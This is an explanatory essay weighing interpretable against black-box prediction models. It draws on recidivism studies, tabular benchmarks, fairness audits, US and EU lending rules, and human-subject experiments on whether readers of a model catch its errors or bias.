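Requiring a model to be readable narrows the choice of models, so the best readable model can't fit the training data better than the best model from a larger family that includes it. It can still predict new cases better, because a larger family has more ways to fit chance patterns. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. She doesn't claim this for every kind of data, and her argument depends on several conditions.

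### Why a simple model might be enough

Rudin argues that for structured data with meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between neural networks or boosted trees and much simpler classifiers. The number of prior arrests, unlike the brightness of a single pixel, is a meaningful feature because someone has already condensed years of records into a figure that bears on the outcome.

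Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that the outcomes should be noisy, meaning that the inputs do not fully determine them. If 70% of people with a certain record reoffend, a model given only that record can be right about at most 70% of them on average, however complex it is. By contrast, a photograph of a chair contains enough information to label it correctly.

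According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), noise leads analysts to simpler models. It makes the labels vary more, so models do worse on new cases than on the training data. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler family, such as shallower trees. The researchers confirmed on 19 data sets that a larger share of the models in that family is about as good as the best one.

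Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, call this share the Rashomon ratio and use it to argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Suppose that n simple models were a random sample from a larger family in which a share r of the models is in the Rashomon set. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is then about

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

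With 500 simple models and a ratio of 1%, the chance is 99.3%. With a ratio of 0.001%, it is only 0.5%.

The simple models used in practice are not a random sample, and Semenova and colleagues call the example artificial. Another of their theorems assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, and that the loss changes by at most K times the distance between two models. The simple model's loss is then at most Kδ higher than the complex model's, so a Rashomon set that allows enough extra loss includes simple models.

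The argument depends mainly on the assumption about neighbours, and Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. A model that is simple in the mathematical sense may also be too long to read. They cite an approximation result for functions made of N constant pieces, such as decision trees. With d inputs, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it with 10 inputs takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many pieces. A tree with thousands of leaves could satisfy the theorem, but nobody could follow it as a whole. The theory therefore makes it plausible that many data sets have an accurate, readable model, but it doesn't guarantee one for any particular data set.

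*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a quick test to run before a long search for a simple model. The analyst trains several very different algorithms, such as boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the search is more likely to succeed.

Rudin also draws on experience. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy generally requires complex models. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. When Rudin's own team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from power engineers, who could read the models and pointed out problems in the data, a benefit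 that comparisons on fixed data sets don't measure.

### Reoffending in Florida and Kentucky

Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with COMPAS on the Broward County data, using ten splits into training and test sets. The rule lists had a mean test accuracy of 0.665 and COMPAS 0.660, a difference of three or four people in a test set of 692. Predicting "no" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

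The near-tie is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, apparently for people on parole, while CORELS learned from the same pretrial population it was tested on. Boosted trees trained on the same data are a much harder test.

Wang and colleagues ran such a test on 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from the state of Kentucky. For each place, they predicted six types of new charge (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour) within six months and within two years, which makes 12 problems. The black boxes included random forests and XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, as well as logistic regressions and linear support vector machines, because these last two can have too many terms to read. The interpretable models were explainable boosting machines,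 RiskSLIM, shallow CART trees and "additive stumps", which add up yes-or-no thresholds for each feature.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, and a lead of one percentage point means ranking one more such pair in a hundred correctly. In Broward County, the best interpretable and best black-box models differed by 0.3 to 1.7 points on the two-year problems and by 0.2 to 2.6 points on the six-month problems, and neither type was consistently better. In Kentucky, they differed by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the two-year problems and by 0.4 to 1.5 points on the six-month problems, and XGBoost was the best black-box model on every problem. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretable models bring no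 practical loss in accuracy.

The interpretable models that predicted about as well as black boxes were mostly explainable boosting machines and additive stumps. Shorter models lost more accuracy. To predict any new charge within two years in Kentucky, RiskSLIM produced a score that adds one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, so it can return only four risks: 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Its AUC was about four points below that of the explainable boosting machine and slightly below that of the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published point score that Kentucky's courts already used. The claim of equal accuracy therefore applies better to additive models, which are read as a set of plots, than to short point scores.

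Testing a model in a different place from where it was trained reduced its performance far more than making it interpretable did. When predicting any new charge within two years, black-box models that Wang and colleagues trained in Kentucky lost 3.5 to 6.0 points in Broward County, and interpretable models showed a similar pattern. Black boxes trained in Broward County lost 5.1 to 8.6 points in Kentucky, and interpretable models lost 4.6 to 12.0. Reoffending peaked between ages 18 and 29 in Broward County but in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. Almost every RiskSLIM model from Broward County used age, and none from Kentucky did. Some of the loss may come from the definitions, because the researchers counted any new charge in Broward County but only charges that led to a conviction in Kentucky. They recommend training models locally and updating them.

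### The fairness audit in Kentucky

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the scores were calibrated across groups and had a similar AUC in each group. They did this only for Kentucky, because the groups in the Broward County data were too small. The table shows the AUC for any new charge within two years.

| | Black | White | Other race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold assessment | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.714 | 0.709 |
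| Explainable boosting machine | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.705 | 0.708 | 0.620 | 0.699 | 0.712 |

Both interpretable models were approximately calibrated for black and white defendants and for women and men. The Arnold score was not calibrated at its highest values, which few people had.

For the "Other" category, which combines several small groups, every model failed both tests. At a given score, a smaller share of people in this category reoffended than in the other groups, so the scores overstated their risk. RiskSLIM, the simplest of the three models, had the largest gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that a lack of data is the cause, since the category makes up only 2.49% of the sample. But that is roughly 6,000 records, three times the size of the whole Broward County data set, so the gap is unlikely to be a chance result.

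The audit is also less demanding than it may seem. Adding the same amount to every black defendant's score would leave the AUC within each group unchanged, so only the calibration test could detect it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether average scores were equal between groups among people who reoffend, and among people who don't, because they thought this would require a subjective judgement about which inputs are biased. This requirement is close to the one at issue in the COMPAS dispute, and it generally conflicts with calibration.

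### Parole in Georgia

In *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022) found a larger loss of accuracy. They used data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, 58% of whom committed a new crime within three years. The models had 62 inputs, including drug tests and employment during parole. The table shows five of the eight models. LASSO is a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes coefficients towards zero. In the last two columns, 1 means equal error rates.

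| | Accuracy | AUC | False positive rate, black relative to white | False negative rate, women relative to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.98 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.79 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| LASSO | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 1.93 |
| Neural network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Decision tree | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.26 | 1.31 |

XGBoost was three percentage points more accurate than LASSO, the better of the two models that Ingram and colleagues count as interpretable. That is more than 200 additional correct predictions on the 7,807 people in the test set. The models ranked differently on fairness. The decision tree came closest to equal treatment of women and men on most measures, but on race it did no better overall than XGBoost, and LASSO tied with the random forest.

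The study is not a strong test of Rudin's claim, because neither interpretable model was a good example of its kind. The tree had 64 leaves, too many for the researchers to print, and LASSO can't model curved effects or interactions between inputs unless someone adds those terms. When Ingram and colleagues trained a second LASSO model to imitate XGBoost, it reproduced only 38% of the variation in XGBoost's predictions, which suggests that XGBoost used curves and interactions that a linear model can't express. An explainable boosting machine can express many of them, but the study did not include one. The black boxes' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.81, a wider spread than in Kentucky, so the test with several algorithms would have indicated that simple models might fall behind here.

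### Benchmarks across many tables

Studies of reoffending cover a small part of the data people apply these methods to. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 tabular data sets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They compared 16 kinds of model on these, including the explainable boosting machine, which they tuned using ranges from its developers. None of the top performers they single out is interpretable. Boosted trees remained strong, neural networks matched or beat them with enough tuning, and tabular foundation models did best on small data sets.

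A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes the labelled cases of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. This gives a reader even less to inspect than an ordinary black box does, because the model produces no separate function for the new data set.

These models have since extended their lead. TabArena ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess, and sets a random forest with default settings at 1,000 points. A lead of 400 points corresponds to ten expected wins for every loss. *TabFM* (2026) reports 1,785 points for the foundation model of that name, so it should beat the default random forest about 99% of the time. A few weeks later, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) presented another foundation model in *TabAbax*, which reached 1,676 points but ranked only 11th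 of 99 entries.

Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and that they could not. The benchmarks make this hard to accept for tabular data in general, but they do not refute her narrower claim about noisy problems. An Elo rating reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. A model that is 0.1 points more accurate on every data set wins every time, even though few hospitals or courts would notice the difference. The rankings also mix noisy outcomes with predictable ones.

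### Which data the claim fits

The claim that an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box is most plausible when the data are a table with meaningful columns and the outcome depends heavily on things the table does not record, as with reoffending or loan default. Even then, a black box may score about a point higher when there are many cases, because a large data set can reveal small patterns that a short model cannot include. The results from Kentucky are consistent with this.

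Images and text mostly fail both conditions. A single pixel or letter means little, and the input usually determines the right label. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate on such data and that the Rashomon effect may be weaker. Tabular data can also fail the second condition, for example when it records precise measurements of a predictable physical process.

Nobody can tell from the type of data alone how much less accurate an interpretable model will be than a black box, so someone has to train both and compare them. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. In Georgia, such a report would have shown a loss of three percentage points, and a parole board could then have asked whether a better interpretable model would close the gap.

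## The argument that interpretability can stand in for fairness

People who recommend interpretable models for the sake of fairness can mean four different things:

- Readability is evidence of fairness, so a readable model is more likely to be fair than a black box.
- Readability helps to achieve fairness, because people who can follow a model find it easier to spot and correct its unfair parts.
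- Readability is part of fairness, because people should be able to follow and dispute the rule behind a decision about them.
- Readability replaces fairness, so nobody has to check how a readable model's results differ between groups.

The two audits in the previous section give little support to the idea that readability is evidence of fairness, though two audits can't rule out a general tendency for readable models to be fairer. In Kentucky, the simplest model had the largest calibration gap for defendants in the "Other" category. In Georgia, the decision tree came closer than XGBoost to equal treatment of women and men, but did no better on race.

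The idea that readability replaces fairness would have the largest practical consequences, because it would let a court or lender skip the group measures altogether. It depends on three premises:

1. People can read the rule.
2. If the rule is unfair, the unfairness shows in the rule.
3. People who see the unfairness can get the rule changed.

Most people can follow a short rule list. Experiments with human readers, described in the next section, are needed to tell whether they notice what is wrong with it. The other two premises can fail even when the model is extremely simple.

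### Readable rules with unequal error rates

The rule list that CORELS found for Broward County has three rules and does not use race. Angelino and colleagues compared its predictions with those of COMPAS and found much the same racial pattern in both. Black defendants had much higher true positive and false positive rates than white defendants, and white defendants had higher false negative rates. ProPublica had called COMPAS biased because of this pattern.

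Angelino and colleagues suggest that the explanation is a difference between the two groups of defendants. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The list predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three prior offences, so this rule applies to more black defendants, including some who would not have reoffended. The list includes the threshold but not the averages, and without some such figures a reader could not work out that the threshold affects the two groups differently.

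Rudin and colleagues tested a still simpler one-line rule, which predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Under this rule, Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, as the first section described, and white defendants had a false negative rate about 10 percentage points higher. An invented example shows that a difference in age alone can produce such gaps. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of younger people and 40% of older people have a new arrest within two years, but group A has more young people than group B.

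| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 24 or under (of whom have a new arrest) | 35 (21) | 25 (15) |
| Over 24 (of whom have a new arrest) | 65 (26) | 75 (30) |
| False positive rate | 14/53 = 26% | 10/55 = 18% |
| False negative rate | 26/47 = 55% | 30/45 = 67% |

The rule treats people of the same age identically, and age means the same thing in both groups, but the error rates still differ between the groups by about 8 and 11 points. Calculating these error rates requires the number of people in each cell of the table, and the rule doesn't include those counts.

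Rudin and colleagues consider defining fairness as equal true and false positive rates across races within each age group. The age rule meets this definition automatically, because it predicts a new arrest for every young person and for no older person, whatever their race. They also point out that any policy aimed at young people would still affect black defendants disproportionately, so the rule can be fair by this definition and unfair by another.

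A rule also does not show how officials recorded the data behind it. Suppose two 30-year-old men have each committed six offences. Police in the first man's district record two out of every three offences, and police in the second man's record one out of three, so the first man's file shows four offences and the second man's shows two. The CORELS list predicts that only the first man will reoffend. Checking the prediction against later arrests may not expose the problem, because the same policing makes the first man more likely to be arrested again. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, their reply to commentators, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) agree that convictions are a better measure than arrests or charges, but they did not have complete conviction data.

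### Where reading does reveal unfairness

The credit card score sheet from the first section adds 2 points towards a predicted default if the customer is a woman. Langlade and colleagues reasonably present this as a case in which interpretability makes discrimination easier to detect. With a black box, an auditor could switch each customer's recorded sex and see whether the predictions change, but this requires access to the model and a set of test records. Anyone with the sheet can see that it adds the same 2 points for every woman.

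The sheet also shows which women the line affects. It predicts default only above 10 points, so the line changes the prediction only for women with 9 or 10 points from the other items. These women either were late in both of the 5-point months and have no other points, or were late in one of those months and have two of the three other 2-point items.

It is less clear how crossing out the line would affect the gap between women and men. The predictions for men would stay the same, and fewer women would be predicted to default. In the training data, women are predicted to default 4.6 percentage points more often than men. The gap would close if exactly 4.6% of the women have 9 or 10 points from the other items. A larger share would reverse the gap, while a smaller one would leave part of it, which would have to come from the items on lateness, education and payments. This share cannot be read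 from the sheet, and Langlade and colleagues did not test the sheet without the line.

The bank could also train a new model without sex as an input. SLIM would then choose items and points again from the remaining attributes, which include other demographic information, and some of these may be proxies for sex. A reader cannot identify a proxy from the score sheet. A university education might add points because graduates default more often, because it correlates with sex, or both, and the sheet would show the same line in each case. To find out, the bank would have to measure the correlation, which requires knowing its customers' sex.

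The CORELS list uses sex openly, since its first rule covers only men, but seeing this does not settle whether it is unfair. CORELS gives each rule the more common outcome among the people it covers, so at least half of the men aged 18 to 20 in the training data must count as reoffenders. At most half of the women of that age with three or fewer prior offences can count as reoffenders, because otherwise the same rule without the word "male" would have made fewer mistakes. Some readers will see the distinction as discrimination against young men, while others will think that dropping it would be unfair to young women.

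### Getting an unfair rule changed

People who agree that a rule is unfair may still disagree on a replacement. Rudin and colleagues note that age and criminal history are the most important predictors of reoffending, and that it is unclear whether any useful predictors remain without them. A court might then go back to relying on judges alone, whose reasoning is also a black box and may be biased. Someone who knows about the racial gap in the age rule could therefore reasonably keep using age.

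Changing the rule can also take technical work. Angelino and colleagues say that developers could add fairness constraints to CORELS, but would have to revise its mathematical bounds and software. Developers can easily delete a rule by hand, but the certificate of optimality would not cover the edited list.

Changing the formula may not change the decisions. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* (2020), Chouldechova agrees that transparency is fundamentally important in many ways, but argues that a simple public formula is not enough to make algorithms do what people want. In criminal justice, algorithms inform decisions but don't make them. The risk of reoffending is only one consideration, and no equation describes how a judge combines it with the others. Judges may therefore use a formula unfairly even when a reader finds nothing wrong with the formula itself.

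Finally, the people with the most reason to object to a model are usually defendants and loan applicants, who do not choose it. A readable rule gives them a better argument, but courts, regulators and legislators determine whether anyone has to consider that argument.

### The case for putting transparency first

Rudin and colleagues argue that the debate about group fairness is stagnating because its definitions conflict, and that courts should insist on transparency first. By transparency they mean that the model is both simple enough to follow and open to the public. They argue that courts could have this now, because simple models predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does. They do not claim that readable models are automatically fair.

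One of their reasons is that people can debate a transparent model more easily, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. ProPublica controlled for age and criminal history in its regression, which suggests that its reporters considered it legitimate for a score to depend on them. But a score that depends only on age has unequal error rates, which were ProPublica's other evidence of bias. If COMPAS had been as simple as the age rule, the reporters would have had to say whether they objected to the use of age, to the way officials collected the data, or to neither. This is a good argument that readability helps people work out what they disagree about. It still depends on someone having measured the error rates, because nobody could have seen the gap by reading the rule.

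Their other reason is that transparency is a form of procedural fairness. Glenn Rodríguez, who was refused parole, had no way to show that the mistake on his COMPAS form mattered. With the CORELS list, a 30-year-old whose file wrongly lists four prior offences instead of three could easily point to the third rule and show that the mistake changed the prediction.

Short models also use fewer inputs, so there is less chance that one of them is wrong. Suppose each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A form with 137 entries, like the COMPAS form, then has about a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. The chance is 23% for the COMPAS violence score, which uses at most 26 entries, and 3% for the CORELS list, which uses three facts. By this calculation, only about 40% of COMPAS forms would have more than one mistake, whereas Rudin and colleagues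 write that a 1% error rate could cause several wrong entries on almost every form.

Simplicity does not prevent all mistakes. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case involving a very simple scoring system. Someone entered far too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history, the court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander.

A judge also needs to know what a score covers. COMPAS risk scores leave out the current charge, so a defendant charged with kidnapping who had no earlier record got the lowest possible score. A judge who doesn't know that the charge is left out might think the low score already reflects it. Similarly, a judge who knows the points for age and past crimes can better weigh a drug treatment programme against the other factors.

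These are good reasons to regard readability as part of fairness, but a readable rule can still be unfair. If a bank published a rule denying loans to everyone in a certain postcode, applicants could check that the bank had their address right and had applied the rule correctly, but they still would not get a loan. The conflict between definitions of fairness does not excuse such a rule. The impossibility results show that no realistic score can satisfy every measure when base rates differ, but one score can still be worse than another on several measures at once, and people who disagree about the measures could agree to reject the worse score.

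Researchers can also find unfairness without a readable model. Rudin and colleagues report in their reply that Chouldechova argues bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She cites studies of an algorithm for managing patients' care and of commercial software that classifies people by gender, in which very simple statistics revealed the unfairness. Rudin and colleagues respond that readability has other benefits, such as catching typing errors and helping judges. Their defence of readability is fair, but in making it they give up the idea that readability can replace measurement.

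They also ask whether ProPublica would have written its article if the public had known that COMPAS was a simple function of age and criminal history. They mean this as a point in favour of readable models, but it also suggests a danger, because the error rates would have been just as unequal and perhaps nobody would have measured them.

### Readable models that stay secret

The arguments for transparency only apply if the people affected can see the model. A readable model can still be secret, and Rudin believes COMPAS is one of these. Northpointe's guide for practitioners presents the violence score as a weighted sum of five parts, but does not give the weights: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and history of noncompliance. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who replied to Rudin and colleagues on Northpointe's behalf, called the weighted sum an informal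 description. Their reply suggests that COMPAS is an ordinary logistic regression with a small set of transformed inputs, which would support Rudin's view.

Defendants do not have full access to the variables and scoring of COMPAS, although according to Jackson and Mendoza every agency that uses it does. In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the use of COMPAS because the scores are only advisory. It required reports containing a score to carry a written warning about its limitations, including that Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Rudin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

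*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) aims to let a lender give every rejected applicant a true reason while keeping its readable model secret from competitors. In a model extraction attack, a competitor sends in many invented applications and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Full explanations make this much easier. For example, if the lender tells one applicant that it rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, the competitor learns the decision for all such people.

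Their method, Faithful Defense, adds conditions that are true of the applicant. A 19-year-old might learn that the lender rejected her because her income is below $5,000 and she is 20 or under. Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful because the model rejects everyone who meets both conditions. They point out that the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else without changing any decision, and the explanation would then match one of the rules exactly. The method chooses the extra conditions that make the explanation cover the fewest people in the training data, within a limit on the explanation's length.

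This may protect the lender, but it makes unfairness harder to find. The 19-year-old could wrongly conclude that the lender held her age against her and that she should apply again at 21. An applicant whom the lender did reject because of age might get an explanation that looks the same. Zhong and colleagues argue that without such protection, companies may keep using black boxes with unfaithful explanations. Applicants may still be better off with a partial reason than a false one, but neither lets them compare their treatment with other people's.

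### Duties to explain and duties not to discriminate

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, impose two separate duties on US lenders. Lenders must give specific reasons when they turn down an application, and they must not discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), who said in 2022 that the right to an explanation "is not diminished simply because a company uses a complex algorithm".

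A lender can comply with its duty to explain a decision and still violate its duty not to discriminate. If a bank used the credit card score sheet for loan applications, it could truthfully tell a woman that her late payments counted against her, even if the 2 points for her sex decided the outcome. A bank using a model that treated women and men alike, but whose decisions nobody could explain, would meet the second duty and violate the first.

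The duties are related in purpose. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) notes that regulators justify the notices to rejected applicants partly as a way to prevent discrimination. But a notice covers only one person's case, and post-hoc explanations of a black box are unreliable signs of whether it is fair. The paper also notes that Regulation B restricts the collection of demographic data about applicants, and without such data lenders cannot compute the group measures directly. Datta and colleagues argue that not collecting sensitive attributes helps discrimination in mortgage lending continue.

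In 2026, the CFPB weakened the rules against discrimination. Regulation B had prohibited lending policies with a disparate impact, meaning discriminatory effects without a legitimate business justification. NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change, traces this "effects test" to 1977. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the test and stated that there is no disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, according to a law firm's guide, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The guide lists three areas of change, none of which is the duty to give reasons.

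A score sheet that adds points for being a woman openly treats women differently, which the Act still prohibits. A sheet without that line might still predict default more often for women because of its other items. Under the old test, this could have been illegal if the lender had no good business reason for those items. In the CFPB's view, unequal results alone no longer violate the Act. Federal enforcement therefore concentrates on intentional discrimination, which a reader can sometimes see in a readable rule, and disregards gaps in results that can be found only by measuring them.

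The courts may not accept this view. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued to stop the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Rouzer wrote for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule. Other federal agencies have taken the same course as the CFPB. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). New Jersey, by contrast, adopted its own disparate-impact rule. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the industry's objection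 that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

Zhong and colleagues trace the European Union's duty to explain high-stakes decisions to its 2016 data protection regulation. Discrimination falls under separate directives, including Directive 2000/43/EC on race and Directive 2004/113/EC on sex in access to goods and services. Both of these directives also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A lender could therefore explain every decision accurately and still break the law by using a proxy for race or sex.

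Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems understandable to the organisations that use them. Langlade and colleagues cite this transparency requirement as a reason to develop interpretable models, but it provides roughly the access that US agencies already have to COMPAS. The requirement does not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

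## Whether people who read a model find its unfairness

A readable model can expose unfairness only if someone reads it and notices what is wrong. People did so in one well-known medical case, but experiments suggest that they don't reliably notice problems, especially when they see the model while deciding individual cases.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to avoid unnecessary hospital admissions. A neural network was more accurate than a rule-based model trained on the same data, but people could read the rules. One rule predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

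AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk, notes that people without medical training can question this rule, but it took doctors to explain it. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so hospitals had probably admitted these patients immediately, often to intensive care. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, adds in slides for another talk that people with asthma often seek care sooner. As a result, patients with asthma died less often than others. The pattern in the data was real, but using it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Caruana thinks the neural network had probably learned the same pattern.

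Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with additive models. Asthma has its own term in such a model, so an expert can see its effect and change it without changing the other terms. Suppose the other terms for a patient with asthma add up to log-odds of −2.0, which is a 12% risk of death. An asthma term of −0.5 lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Setting the term to zero returns it to 12%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 18%.

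The correct number can't be learned from the data, because nearly all the patients with asthma received extra care. Caruana notes that collecting the correct data would be unethical, presumably because doctors would have to withhold that care, so the new value depends on medical judgement. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining might not solve the problem either. A retrained model could shift part of the asthma effect to a related condition, and Caruana (2022) lists other conditions that lowered the predicted risk, including heart disease and an obstructed airway.

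Caruana also considers the unedited model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under normal care, while a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without admission. Readers can't tell from the curves alone whether the asthma term is a mistake, because that depends on what the model is for.

The asthma case shows that people can find a dangerous pattern by reading a model, but not how often they do. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what almost everyone believes. Readers would be less likely to notice a harmful rule that matched their expectations, and Caruana worries about bad patterns that the rule-based model did not reveal.

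### Whether a clear model helps people catch its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. The first three experiments also varied whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

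The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. These prices worked reasonably well for ordinary apartments, but the model priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than one of the same size with one bathroom. The researchers included this invented apartment to test whether people would correct an obviously excessive prediction.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Correction of the excessive price |
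|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with the clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse with the clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated all prices before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse with the clear model, but no significant difference with the warning |

People who saw the clear two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But they followed good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, and they were less likely to correct the bad one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people who saw the clear model from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a simple warning removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation.

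The researchers themselves easily found the fault by looking at the coefficients. They saw that the model put a very high value on bathrooms and designed an apartment to exploit it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Like the pneumonia researchers, they were examining the model as a whole, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. A loan officer or judge who uses a readable model usually works as the participants did, one case at a time.

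The experiments did not involve fairness, and professionals might do better than laypeople recruited online. But the results are a good reason not to assume that people shown a formula will check it.

### Noticing bias and acting on it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people notice bias against women in a lending model. They took real loans from the website Prosper and assigned genders to the borrowers so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. They trained logistic regressions on these data, some using gender and others using the borrower's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

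Each of the 350 participants first judged ten applicants while seeing the model's predictions. The model predicted repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The women's rate was 0.67 times the men's, which fails the 80 percent rule. For 206 participants, a bar chart also showed how much each displayed feature had contributed to the prediction. The bars came directly from the regression's weights, not from a post-hoc approximation.

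People who saw the charts were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair when it used gender, but the charts made no significant difference when it used the university. In both cases, people with charts accepted fewer women than people without them, so their decisions were less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts may have helped people rationalise the predictions instead of challenging them. The charts also made decisions more accurate, but the researchers had built the link between gender and repayment into the data, so following the biased model counted as being right.

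Participants then learned that the model had failed the 80 percent rule, and some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women. They then judged ten more applicants. Among people without charts, learning that the model had failed the rule had no significant effect by itself. Also learning about the universities made more of them call the model unfair, but it did not make their decisions significantly more equal.

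The combination of charts and disclosures worked better. When the bias came from the university, people were better at recognizing the unfairness and made more equal decisions. When it came from gender, people accepted more women, but the ratio between women and men did not improve significantly. Some of these changes may come from the survey between the two rounds, which asked whether the model was fair to different genders. Even so, the charts seem to have been useful mainly after someone had measured the model's results and told people about the problem.

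Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, separated the words a model uses from the results it produces. They asked 600 people to decide whether each of 14 short biographies belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same recommendations, eight of which were right. The other six followed stereotypes and mislabelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

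A third of the participants saw only the recommendations. The others also saw highlighted words from one of two logistic regressions that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. One regression used job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other used words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

| | No highlighting | Job-related words | Gendered words |
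|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people's decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men in the share of professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | More than 19.3 points | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and accepting every recommendation would have given 57% accuracy. Both models made exactly the same mistakes about women and men, but people rated the one with gendered words a point less fair, so they were evidently judging the words rather than the results.

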